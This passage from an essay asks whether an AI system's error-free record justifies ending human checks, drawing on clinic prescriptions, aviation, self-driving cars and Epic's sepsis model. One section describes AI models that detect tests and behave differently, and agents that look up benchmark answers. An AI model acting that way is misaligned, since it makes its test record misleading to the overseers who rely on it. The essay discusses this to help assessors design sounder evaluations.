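| p = 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| p = 0.9 | 0.996 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

When the next stretch is as long as the record, the guarantee is 2√p / (1 + √p), whatever the length. A record of 10,000 clean cases therefore supports the next 10,000 exactly as well as a record of 250 supports the next 250. As the next stretch grows much longer than the record, the guarantee falls towards p, because a system that can fail eventually will.

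The row of zeros shows that even 250 clean cases guarantee nothing without some other ground for confidence. With p = 0, the manager has given no weight to the system being free of failures and has said nothing about how often it fails. That is consistent with being certain that it fails on nearly every request, and no record can overturn a certainty. Salako and Muhammad expect readers to find such zeros too conservative. They reply that the method can only be as conservative as the assessor's beliefs and observations allow, so a zero shows that the evidence is too weak to rule out the worst case.

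A single failure also reduces the guarantee to zero, because it proves that the system is imperfect and the manager has not said how good an imperfect system might be. To get a useful answer after a failure, he would have to say more at the start, such as how likely it is that the system's failure rate is tiny but above zero.

An assessor could instead specify a complete prior, a probability for every possible failure rate. That makes the answer look better, partly because it adds assumptions that nobody has justified. Salako and Muhammad compare the two approaches for an assessor who wants 99% confidence that the next 46 cases will be clean. If she treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, she needs 4,602 clean cases. If she specifies only a few of the probabilities in that prior, she needs between about 39,000 and 47,000.

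Sometimes a test run ends in a failure and the supplier repairs the fault. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that keeping the failure in the record and assuming that the repair made no difference is more cautious than starting the count again from zero. With the complete prior, the assessor then needs 9,229 cases in total after one failure and 13,855 after two.

The weak point of the simple method is p. It might be reasonable to give a short, fully specified program a 90% chance of never failing, but few people could defend that figure for a language model that reads patients' files. Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, says that such confidence comes from extreme scrutiny of a system's requirements, design and code, and that machine learning offers only training data in their place. The clinic may find it easier to argue that the system fails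 very rarely than that it never fails.

### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

Aviation engineers faced these limits long before machine learning became common. A frequently quoted requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that if a system only just met this requirement, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft using it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the requirement is not excessive.

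For an observer who starts with a particular form of complete ignorance about a piece of software's reliability, the chance that it will run for a further time t after running without failure for a time t₀ is t₀ / (t₀ + t). A period without failure gives only even odds of another of the same length. Rushby applies this to an aircraft type that will fly about a billion hours in its operational life but that developers can test for only about 100,000. If the tests show no failures, the chance of another 100,000 hours without failure is about 50%. By the same formula, the chance of a billion hours without failure is about 1 in 10,000.

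These even odds differ from the zero that conservative Bayesian inference gives an assessor with no prior confidence, because the two methods represent ignorance differently. The 1993 formula uses one particular spread of probability over the possible failure rates, and the even odds depend partly on that spread. The conservative method allows any spread that the assessor has not ruled out. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that people can quibble about how to represent ignorance, but point out that no choice closes a gap of several orders of magnitude between what developers can test and what they need to show. An observer who wants very high assurance has to start with very strong beliefs, and those beliefs need a scientific basis.

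Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command-and-control system whose average time to the next failure grew by a factor of 3.6 between its 40th and 130th failures, which took almost 12 times as much total testing. Common faults show up early and testers remove them, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

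Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, calculated test times for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for ten billion hours on average before failing, which is 1.14 million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli also modelled how a real program improved under debugging, and found that the last fault that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years to appear.

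Butler and Finelli found one exception, a system that receives inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. At a tenth of a second per test, showing the same reliability takes about 32 years for a system that gets one input an hour, 1.3 years for one input a day and 16 days for one a month. The clinic's system might qualify, since it could perhaps process 30,000 old requests in a night. But they warn that testers must also check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. At two minutes a request, the pharmacist would need 1,000 hours to check them all.

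### How many miles show that a car is safe

The same calculation applies to self-driving cars, with miles in place of cases. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Their benchmark was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The times below assume 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

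| What the cars must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no failures at all, that their rate is no higher than the human one (95% confidence) | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| What their rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| That their rate is lower, if it is in fact 20% lower | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

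The top row is the zero-failure bound again, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is 275 million miles. The other rows are more realistic because they allow for crashes. The bottom row also allows for bad luck by giving the distance at which a test would detect the improvement 80% of the time. The distance grows rapidly as the improvement shrinks, and proving a death rate only 5% below the human one would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot prove the cars safe by driving them before putting them on sale.

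A less demanding test would show only that the cars are not worse than people by more than some small margin. This could take fewer miles if the cars were really safer than people. Accepting a lower level of confidence would also reduce the miles needed. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for individual components, but few regulators would accept that for deaths.

The number of miles that autonomous cars must drive without a death to show they are safe depends on how confident the assessor was beforehand. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied a version of conservative Bayesian inference to a company that aims for a death rate 100 times lower than the human one. If an assessor is already 90% confident that the company has met its goal, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that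 the cars are at least as safe as people. If she starts out only 10% confident, she needs 476 million. The 275 million in the table lies between the two because the standard calculation doesn't include prior confidence. On this evidence, disagreement over how many miles are enough is largely about whether the 90% was justified.

### What Waymo's mileage can settle

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, is a good test of this arithmetic. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously from 2009 to 2015. By 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads, and its yearly mileage was increasing. The table applies the 2013 US rates for human drivers to these and longer distances.

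| Miles | Reported crashes | Reported injuries | Deaths | Chance of no deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 2.5 | 1 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 20 million | 38 | 15 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 100 million | 190 | 77 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 275 million | 523 | 212 | 3 | 5% |

Google's 1.3 million miles are too few to prove much about how safe its cars were. The cars were in 11 crashes, of which two caused injuries and none a death. Seven of the 11 were too minor to need a report to the motor vehicle authorities, and people rarely report such bumps, so the fairer comparison with the 2.5 crashes in the table is the other four. That difference is well within the range of chance. A 2016 comparison by Blanco and colleagues, cited by Kalra and Paddock, found that Google's cars might have fewer crashes that damage only property, but it could not reach a conclusion about injuries or deaths.

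A record of 20 million miles can prove more about injuries. If a fleet caused eight injuries over that distance, when human drivers would be expected to cause 15, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because drivers with the human injury rate would do that well only about 3% of the time. The record would still be too short to show whether the fleet causes fewer deaths. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have an 80% chance of killing nobody in 20 million miles, and a one-in-three chance even in 100 million.

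A fleet with fewer crashes and injuries may well cause fewer deaths too, but the lower counts don't prove it. A car that rarely hits anything could still have a fault that shows up once in 50 million miles and kills someone when it does, and such a fault would barely change the crash count.

Companies also report a much more common event, the disengagement, in which control passes from the software to a human driver. Zhao and colleagues used 51 months of Waymo's figures to forecast disengagements and found such forecasts useful for planning tests. They warn against treating the figures as a measure of safety, partly because that would reward companies for reducing disengagements instead of accidents. Better software may also make drivers trust the car more and pay less attention, so that they fail to take over when they should.

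### Which humans to compare with

Critics have questioned the human benchmark in these comparisons. Driverless Future, a commentator's blog, argues that researchers should count fatal crashes rather than deaths, and puts the required distance without a fatal crash at 291 million miles. The objection is sound because two deaths in the same collision are not independent failures, but it changes the distance by only 6%.

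Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disputes the need for billions of miles. Using a "Vision Zero" criterion for fatal crashes, he finds that test fleets in California, the United States as a whole and China need only millions of miles for 95% confidence. The mileage depends heavily on which human drivers the cars are compared with. A fleet in Sweden would need 1.9 billion miles because drivers there already have so few fatal crashes. Young disagrees with Kalra and Paddock less than it seems, since their figure for cars that never kill anyone is also in the millions. Their estimates reach billions when the cars sometimes kill people and are only modestly safer than human drivers.

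A national average also includes people few would choose as a standard. Alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal US crashes, and motorcyclists die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile. A sober taxi driver would be a tougher benchmark for a self-driving taxi. Kalra and Paddock defend the average by arguing that autonomous vehicles could eventually replace all kinds of travel, including motorcycling. Leaving out motorcyclists would lower the human death rate and so increase the miles the cars must drive. The right benchmark depends on whose driving the cars will replace.

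Kalra and Paddock acknowledge that the benchmark is uncertain in other ways. One year's figures only estimate the underlying human rate. Drivers also fail to report perhaps 60% of crashes and about 25% of injuries, so a company that records every minor crash will look bad by comparison. The human rate also changes over time. US deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design. They say a proper test would treat the human rate as uncertain too, which would require even more miles.

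Some human benchmarks are easier to beat. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a moderately dependable machine could reduce the risk where people are known to fail often, as they thought was true of some surgery. If the clinic's doctors made a bad renewal in 2% of cases, a system no better than they are would have less than a 1% chance of handling 250 cases without one. A clean record over 250 cases would then be good evidence that the system beats the doctors on requests like these. But the manager would first need to know the doctors' error rate, so someone would have to review a few hundred of their renewals against the same standard the pharmacist applied to the system.

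## Whether the record covers the cases to come

Suppose the clinic's system fails on 0.1% of routine renewal requests and 10% of complicated ones, such as those from patients who have kidney disease and take seven medicines. During the trial, 1% of requests were complicated, so the overall failure rate was 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10%, or about 0.2%. Then the clinic opens the system to all its patients, and complicated requests rise to 10% of the total. The failure rate becomes 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1.1%, which is more than five times the rate in the trial even though the system is unchanged.

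The trial would probably have given no warning. A system that fails 0.2% of the time has a 61% chance of handling 250 requests without a failure. At a failure rate of 1.1%, the chance is 6%. The upper limit the manager calculated from his clean run applies only to requests that arrive in roughly the same proportions as the ones the pharmacist checked.

### Counting cases by kind

If the manager knows the failure rate for each kind of request, he can correct for a change in the mix by multiplying each rate by the share of requests he expects of that kind and adding up the results. Statisticians call this reweighting. But a short record contains few complicated requests. If only three of the 250 were complicated, the zero-failure calculation puts the upper limit on the failure rate for complicated requests at 63%. If they became 10% of the total, the system could fail on more than 6% of all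 requests even if it never failed on a routine one, compared with the 1.2% limit calculated from the whole record.

To show that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 100 complicated requests, he needs 299 that it handles without a failure. At three a month, that would take more than eight years. He can get results sooner by pulling complicated requests from old files, running them through the system and having the pharmacist check the answers. He then has to reweight these results too, because a trial full of hard cases makes a system look worse than it will be in ordinary use.

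Trials often begin with easy cases so that early mistakes do less harm. A trial can also leave out hard cases unintentionally, if a receptionist sends awkward requests straight to a doctor or the system itself passes them on. The manager can check for this by comparing the trial's patients with the previous year's, by age, number of medicines and recent hospital stays. Using a random sample of all requests would avoid the problem. He should also ask whether the supplier plans to make the system pass fewer requests to doctors, because it would then decide kinds of cases that aren't in the record.

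Reweighting works only for kinds of case that somebody has thought to separate. People are poor judges of which tasks are alike for a machine, so a group of cases that looks uniform to the pharmacist may include a type that the machine often gets wrong. Splitting the record in several ways might reveal that type, but 250 cases are too few for many splits.

### The Epic sepsis model at other hospitals

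Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US medical records software company, released a model that scores patients for their risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Staff still decided what to do, but hospitals had to judge whether the model's results elsewhere would hold for their own patients.

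Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). This measure is the chance that the model scores a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only about one in eight involved sepsis. It correctly identified only 183 patients whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

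Epic and the Michigan team also defined sepsis differently. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's IHPI, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considers imprecise. The Michigan team used criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Medicare, according to NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute. A hospital that accepts a supplier's figure also accepts the supplier's definition of a failure, so it should find out what that definition is.

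Results also varied by hospital, from 0.54 to 0.72 when Lyons and colleagues tested the model at nine networked hospitals in 2023. The two hospitals with the worst results had the highest rates of sepsis, about 12% of patients, while the two with the best had rates below 5%. Across all outside tests of the original model, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83, from worse than chance to the top of Epic's range.

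Patel and colleagues pooled the outside tests of this model and several others that Epic sells.

| Epic model | Epic's own figure | Outside studies, pooled | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Sepsis (original version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

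The deterioration model, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, performed well on average, but its scores ranged from 0.63 in a group of 500 COVID patients to 0.85 among surgical patients at one hospital. A system's performance can drop sharply even within one institution. The readmission model scored 0.72 for Duke University Hospital patients overall, but 0.51 in a Duke medical school study of 467 patients receiving antibiotics by drip or injection outside hospital. Hospitals can test for this at a new site or in a new patient group by running the system without acting on its decisions, then comparing those decisions with what happened to the patients.

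### What happened to the model afterwards

Epic released a second version in November 2022. As *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains, this version learns from each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The results ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported.

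The original model scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same visits, so in one health system it did slightly better than Epic had claimed. A good result at one site was not evidence that the model would work at another. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 were still using the old one.

The new version also needs local settings. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients. The model did better at hospitals where a larger share of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, and Wong, Currey and colleagues think it is probably worse at predicting sepsis that develops during a hospital stay.

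The result also depends on how researchers count cases. The figures above treat each hospital visit as one case. When they instead tested whether each score correctly predicted sepsis within the next four hours, the range fell to 0.75–0.86, and staff would have had to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one true case. A buyer should ask for the figure that matches how staff will use the system.

### Information the system never receives

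The new sepsis model is unreliable during a patient's first hour in hospital unless a blood count is available, and Epic advises against using its scores before then. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. At a threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases, the model would have caught about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

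A reviewer who sees only what the system sees cannot detect failures that come from missing information. Suppose a hospital has given one of the clinic's patients a heart drug that interacts with her blood-pressure pills, and the clinic's file doesn't mention it. The system renews the prescription, the pharmacist reads the same file and agrees, and the decision is recorded as correct. To test for this, the manager could phone a random sample of patients, ask what they are taking, and have the pharmacist judge those decisions again with the answers. He should also count how often the fields that the system relies on are empty, both at this clinic and at any new site.

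Sometimes a system affects the evidence used to judge it. The four-system study counted patients as septic only if doctors had ordered both antibiotics and a test for infection. An alert might prompt a doctor to order them, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. However, sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version arrived, so the effect was probably small.

### Reusing evidence after a change

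When conditions change, people often either keep the whole record or discard it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes a compromise. In its example, a self-driving car has driven in a city through autumn and winter without a failure and will now drive there in spring and summer. The car and the roads are the same, but difficult scenarios, such as rain or poor visibility, make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving.

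From this, an assessor is 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. She is also 80% confident, for each season, that it fails in no more than 1 in 10,000 scenarios. She wants to know how confident she can be that it fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. The researchers answer with conservative Bayesian inference.

After 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, her confidence is at least 84.4%. With 1,000 clean winter scenarios as well, it is about 89.9%. The winter record raises her confidence as much as about 120 more summer scenarios would, so each summer scenario counts as much as about eight winter ones. More winter driving would add less and less, because her starting beliefs limit how far winter evidence can raise her confidence.

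The eight-to-one ratio depends on the numbers in the example, so the clinic should not use it. The argument also assumes that the new conditions are no worse. Less rain is a good reason to believe this, but summer may bring other hazards, such as more cyclists. Someone moving from summer to winter would have no such reason, and neither would a manager who moved his system from a clinic with healthy patients to one with frail ones.

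The paper assumes that the car's software does not change and leaves updates to future work. The clinic can test an update in a way that a car company mostly cannot, by running the same 250 requests through the new version and having the pharmacist read any decision that changed. If no decision changed, the clinic has the same evidence about the new version as about the old one, provided the supplier has not used those requests in training. The log has to show which version made each decision, because a supplier may update the software without telling anyone.

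### Failures that the log describes too briefly

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor in a self-driving car. The monitor either allows each manoeuvre the car proposes or intervenes. It can fail by intervening when there is no danger (a false positive) or by missing a danger (a false negative). A log may record that the monitor failed without recording which kind of failure it was.

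In the example, the assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor meets a target of about one failure in nine billion decisions. She needs to be 95% confident that its failure rate is below a chosen limit. As long as no failures occur, she needs the same number of clean decisions to reach that confidence whether or not the log would distinguish the two types.

Then the monitor fails once, after about 900 billion clean decisions. By the calculation, she needs roughly another 10 billion clean decisions to regain 95% confidence if the log doesn't record the type of failure, and about 10 trillion if it does. The second figure assumes she has evidence that even a good monitor sometimes fails in each way. Without that evidence, she can't rule out that a good monitor would never fail the way this one did, so no number of clean decisions is enough.

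A less detailed log can lead to more confidence because the method's answer is conservative only for the evidence entered, and leaving out the type of failure can leave out unfavourable evidence. Salako and Muhammad's remedy is to repeat the calculation for every possible combination of types and use the lowest answer. For two unlabelled failures, the possible combinations are two false positives, two false negatives, or one of each.

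Their targets are illustrative, but the same problem could arise in the clinic, where "two errors in 300" might mean two needless refusals or two dangerous renewals. Refusals are also harder to judge, because nobody sees what would have happened if the patient had received the pills. Salako and Muhammad similarly point out that when a car brakes and nothing bad follows, that doesn't show the braking was necessary. Someone has to infer what would have happened otherwise from what was known beforehand, and may get it wrong.

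### Agents that handle the same task differently each time

An AI agent may succeed at a task and then fail when it tries the same task again. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted two sets of tasks, with five tries at every task. The first set had 165 tasks that required web browsing, working with files and reasoning in several steps. The second simulated airline customer service, where agents issue refunds and change bookings. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the second set's 50 tasks, so the study used only the other 26.

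The consistency score is the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. A task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Four successes in five score 0.36, and three in five score 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models, and the newest did not reliably improve on both sets of tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models find more ways to attempt a task.

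Inconsistency does not by itself undermine the bound from a clean run if each request is new and the system handles it once, because the record already includes the effect of chance variation. But inconsistency does make failures harder to isolate. If an agent always fails on the same 40% of tasks, its users can learn which ones they are and give them to a person. They can't do this if it fails 40% of the time on every task. A single success is also weaker evidence that the next attempt will succeed. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt has only a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

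Small differences in wording also matter. Most models handled the change when the researchers renamed data fields or made tools fail, but many did worse when an instruction was rephrased without changing its meaning. A record based on one pharmacist's instructions might therefore not show how the system will handle her colleagues' instructions. The manager can test this by giving the system the same request in several wordings.

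*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) attributes the variation between an agent's attempts to randomness while it works, ambiguous instructions and changes in its behaviour. Clearer instructions may fix only some of this. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends more repeated runs where results vary or mistakes are costly, with minimum acceptable results set in advance. It also advises against combining the measures into one score. That seems right when deciding whether to stop monitoring an agent, because a good average can hide a rare disaster. Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall score but leave safety out of it for this reason.

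Their results cover only two sets of tasks, with one agent design for each, and rely on another AI model to judge whether the agents broke rules. Developers have since released stronger models. By mid-2026, the newest models broke fewer rules in the airline tasks, though wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

### Longer and more open tasks

A record of short tasks is weak evidence about long ones. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes 95% of five-step tasks but only 61% of fifty-step tasks. Real agents may do better, because they sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, or worse, if one error makes the next more likely. Rabanser and colleagues cite Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in 2023 became argumentative and invented facts during long conversations, until Microsoft limited their length.

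The manager can check whether the AI does worse on longer tasks by sorting the record by number of steps and seeing whether failures, cost or time rise. He should then test it on tasks as long as the ones he plans to hand over, and claim nothing about longer ones.

A more basic difficulty is that open-ended tasks have no fixed mix of cases to sample from. An agent that works on the web may meet any page, tool or instruction. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that engineers' usual definition of reliability, the probability of running without failure under stated conditions, does not directly apply to such agents. One answer is to narrow the task. A clinic can count the requests to renew 40 named medicines for adults, but it can't list everything that might happen if it tells an agent to look after a patient's medication.

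### Systems that recognise a test

Some AI models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. The patients in a test may have made-up names, their files may be unusually complete, or the situation may look designed to tempt the model into a mistake. A model that detects these clues may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. This can happen without an intention to deceive, because training may have produced different behaviour in situations that look like tests. Either way, a clean test record may not be typical of the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

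The clinic's trial is less exposed to this problem because its requests came from real patients. But if the system's instructions mentioned a pilot, or a pharmacist who would check every decision, the conditions would change when the checks stopped. The manager could rerun the old requests with and without those words, several times each, to separate a real difference in the decisions from chance variation. A difference would give him reason to doubt the record. Finding none would be less informative, because the model might recognise both versions as tests.

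Agents can also pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure. Rabanser and colleagues mention agents that look up a benchmark's answers online, and recommend tests that generate new cases each time. The clinic could similarly test the system on requests that arrived after the supplier finished training it.

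## What can justify going beyond the record

The clinic's manager can rerun old requests, reword them and try the system on new ones, but every case he checks will be in the past by the time he decides. To stop the reviews, he has to assume that the system will handle unchecked requests as it handled the checked ones. More successes can't justify that assumption, because he would need it to draw any conclusion from them about future requests. David Hume posed this problem of induction in the eighteenth century, and no solution is generally accepted.

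People settle for some reason to think that the new cases resemble the old ones in whatever produced the success. One system might open each patient's kidney results and refuse the renewal if they are abnormal, while another never opens them. If all 250 patients in the record had healthy kidneys, both systems would have the same clean record, but only the first would refuse a renewal for a patient with failing kidneys. So the manager needs to know something about why the earlier decisions were right.

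### One system, several failure rates

Suppose a larger clinic uses the same system, and its pharmacist has found 10 failures in 1,000 decisions. The next request comes from a man with kidney disease who has taken the same pills for five years. The pharmacist can use the record to describe him in several ways.

| Group he belongs to | Decisions | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
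| Patients with kidney disease | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| Patients on the same pills for five years | 400 | 1 | 0.25% |
| Patients with both features | 10 | 0 | Anything up to 26% |

This is the reference-class problem. This man's case belongs to many groups with different failure rates, and the counts don't show which rate applies to him. The narrowest group has only ten cases, though it seems the fairest choice. If the pharmacist kept adding details, the group would shrink to this man alone, and she would have no record to go on.

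She can choose sensibly only if she knows what causes the failures. If the system misreads kidney results, the 4% is closer to the truth. If it mishandles recent changes of dose, the patient is more like the 400 whose pills stayed the same. She could reread the ten bad decisions to find out. The manager of the first clinic has no bad decisions to reread, so he can't learn from his clean record which differences between patients affect the system's decisions.

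### Relying on a process nobody can follow

Perhaps nobody needs to know how a system works if it works dependably. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, defend this kind of view for computer simulations. They start from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's observation that no one could know every relevant step of a large computation. The steps may go by too fast to see, and even someone who could see them all would not have time to check them. If scientists had to check every step before they were entitled to believe a result, they could not believe their own simulations.

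Durán and Formanek reply with computational reliabilism, a version of the process reliabilism that Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. On Goldman's theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In his example, a reliable espresso machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck. On Durán and Formanek's version, researchers may believe a simulation's result if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time. Durán has since extended the idea to algorithms more widely.

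A history of success is one of four sources of reliability they list. Another is verification and validation. Verification means checking that a program correctly computes the model its designers intended, and validation means comparing its results with the world. The third is robustness analysis, which identifies results that several differently structured models share. The fourth is expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic. The pharmacist's reviews are a form of validation, and the manager could approximate robustness analysis by giving the same requests to a system built in another way. Verification would be harder, because nobody has written down exactly what a language model should compute when it renews a prescription.

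Doctors already rely on treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades without being sure why it works. Treatments with persuasive explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer returning, until trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A that were supposed to protect them. They got more cancer, and more of them died, than people who didn't take the supplements. On this evidence, a careful test of whether something works deserves more weight than a persuasive explanation of why it should.

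Some critics answer that a less accurate model may be better for patients if doctors can interpret it, because they can use it more intelligently. That argument is much weaker when a system acts unwatched, since no doctor reads the output. A more serious difference from aspirin is that software updates can change the system. Drug trials also enrol far more patients than the clinic has observed.

In its original form, reliabilism doesn't require a manager to know that a system is reliable before he can be justified in trusting it. Someone who learns algebra from a sound textbook has justified beliefs without first proving that algebra is reliable. The usual complaint is that a system's reliability doesn't help a manager who can't tell whether it is reliable. Durán and Formanek think that scientists also need reasons to trust each method used to show that a simulation is reliable, though they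 admit that they cannot say where the chain of reasons ends. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* likewise argues that those responsible for a system cannot assume its results are correct, since an error could have serious moral and legal consequences.

For the clinic, the chain can end at something people there already accept, such as the pharmacist's ability to judge one patient's file. Similarity is harder to establish. Durán and Formanek say that a process that is reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a similar one, other things being equal, but the reference-class problem leaves open whether the man with kidney disease is similar to the earlier patients. A reliabilist can reply that the manager should find out by experiment, changing one feature of a request at a time to see which changes affect the decision. This is a good reply, but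 it limits the manager's justification to the features he thought to change.

Humphreys also objects that a process can be right almost every time and still make a rare error so bad that its good average doesn't excuse it. The manager could set a separate, stricter limit for dangerous renewals, but a stricter limit needs a much longer record, which he may never be able to collect.

### Understanding the parts and guarding the rest

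Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear shutdown systems can't collect such records either. According to Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, these engineers instead examine a system's design and construction until they have good reason to think it contains few or no faults, and then test it for as long as they can. Suppose this scrutiny makes them 95% confident that the system has no faults, and it then gets through a test of any length without a failure. By the formula for conservative Bayesian inference, the chance that it will then run about ten times as long without a failure is at least 96%. Without the scrutiny, the test record doesn't guarantee any minimum chance of avoiding failure in later use.

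Bloomfield and Rushby think such confidence is currently out of reach for machine learning, so they recommend trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler components, or guards, that engineers can understand. For example, an AI system might fly an unmanned aircraft. Nobody would need to trust it to keep the aircraft inside a permitted area, because a conventional navigation system would check the aircraft's position and a conventional guidance system would take over if it strayed.

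The clinic could add a guard of this kind, a short program that blocks any renewal if the last kidney test is more than a year old, the dose has changed or the medicine is not on an approved list. A programmer could check every line, so the manager could make a strong claim about those three errors even if he knew little about the AI.

Guards work less well when they have to interpret the world. To stop a self-driving car from hitting someone, a guard must detect where people are, which usually also takes machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a woman walking with a bicycle. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that used the same classifications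 could have made the same mistake. The clinic's guard has a similar weakness, because it can't block a dangerous combination of drugs if one of them is missing from the file.

A second AI system could act as the guard, but how much it helps depends on whether the two systems fail independently. If each fails once in 10,000 cases and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million cases. But some cases are hard for any system. If the guard also fails on one in ten of the cases the first system gets wrong, both fail together once in 100,000 cases, 1,000 times as often. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that engineers can't feasibly confirm that failures are independent. Their best reply is to make the last guard in the chain simple enough for engineers to verify by ordinary means, so that the argument doesn't depend on independence. This works for the clinic's three rules,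 but not for errors that no simple rule describes.

Bloomfield and Rushby require less assurance for less critical systems, which helps answer a reliabilist who might also object that this standard would have kept aspirin off the market. They suggest a failure rate of about one in a billion for strong assurance, one in a million for modest and one in a thousand for weak. For less critical systems, they accept operating experience and statistical testing combined with a modest amount of analysis. The clinic's target of one bad renewal in 10,000 falls between weak and modest, so the manager could reasonably combine a long record, a few simple guards and some study of how the system goes wrong. The two views conflict much more over a system whose failure could kill hundreds of people at once.

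### Whether a machine can be trusted at all

Some philosophers would say that the manager is asking the wrong question. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it. He grants that they can have confidence in it, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But he thinks trust also requires that the other party could betray them and that it acts from goodwill or a sense of what it owes them. An AI system feels nothing towards a patient and nobody can hold it morally responsible, so a patient whose renewal goes wrong may be disappointed by the system but cannot be betrayed by it, as she could be by a person.

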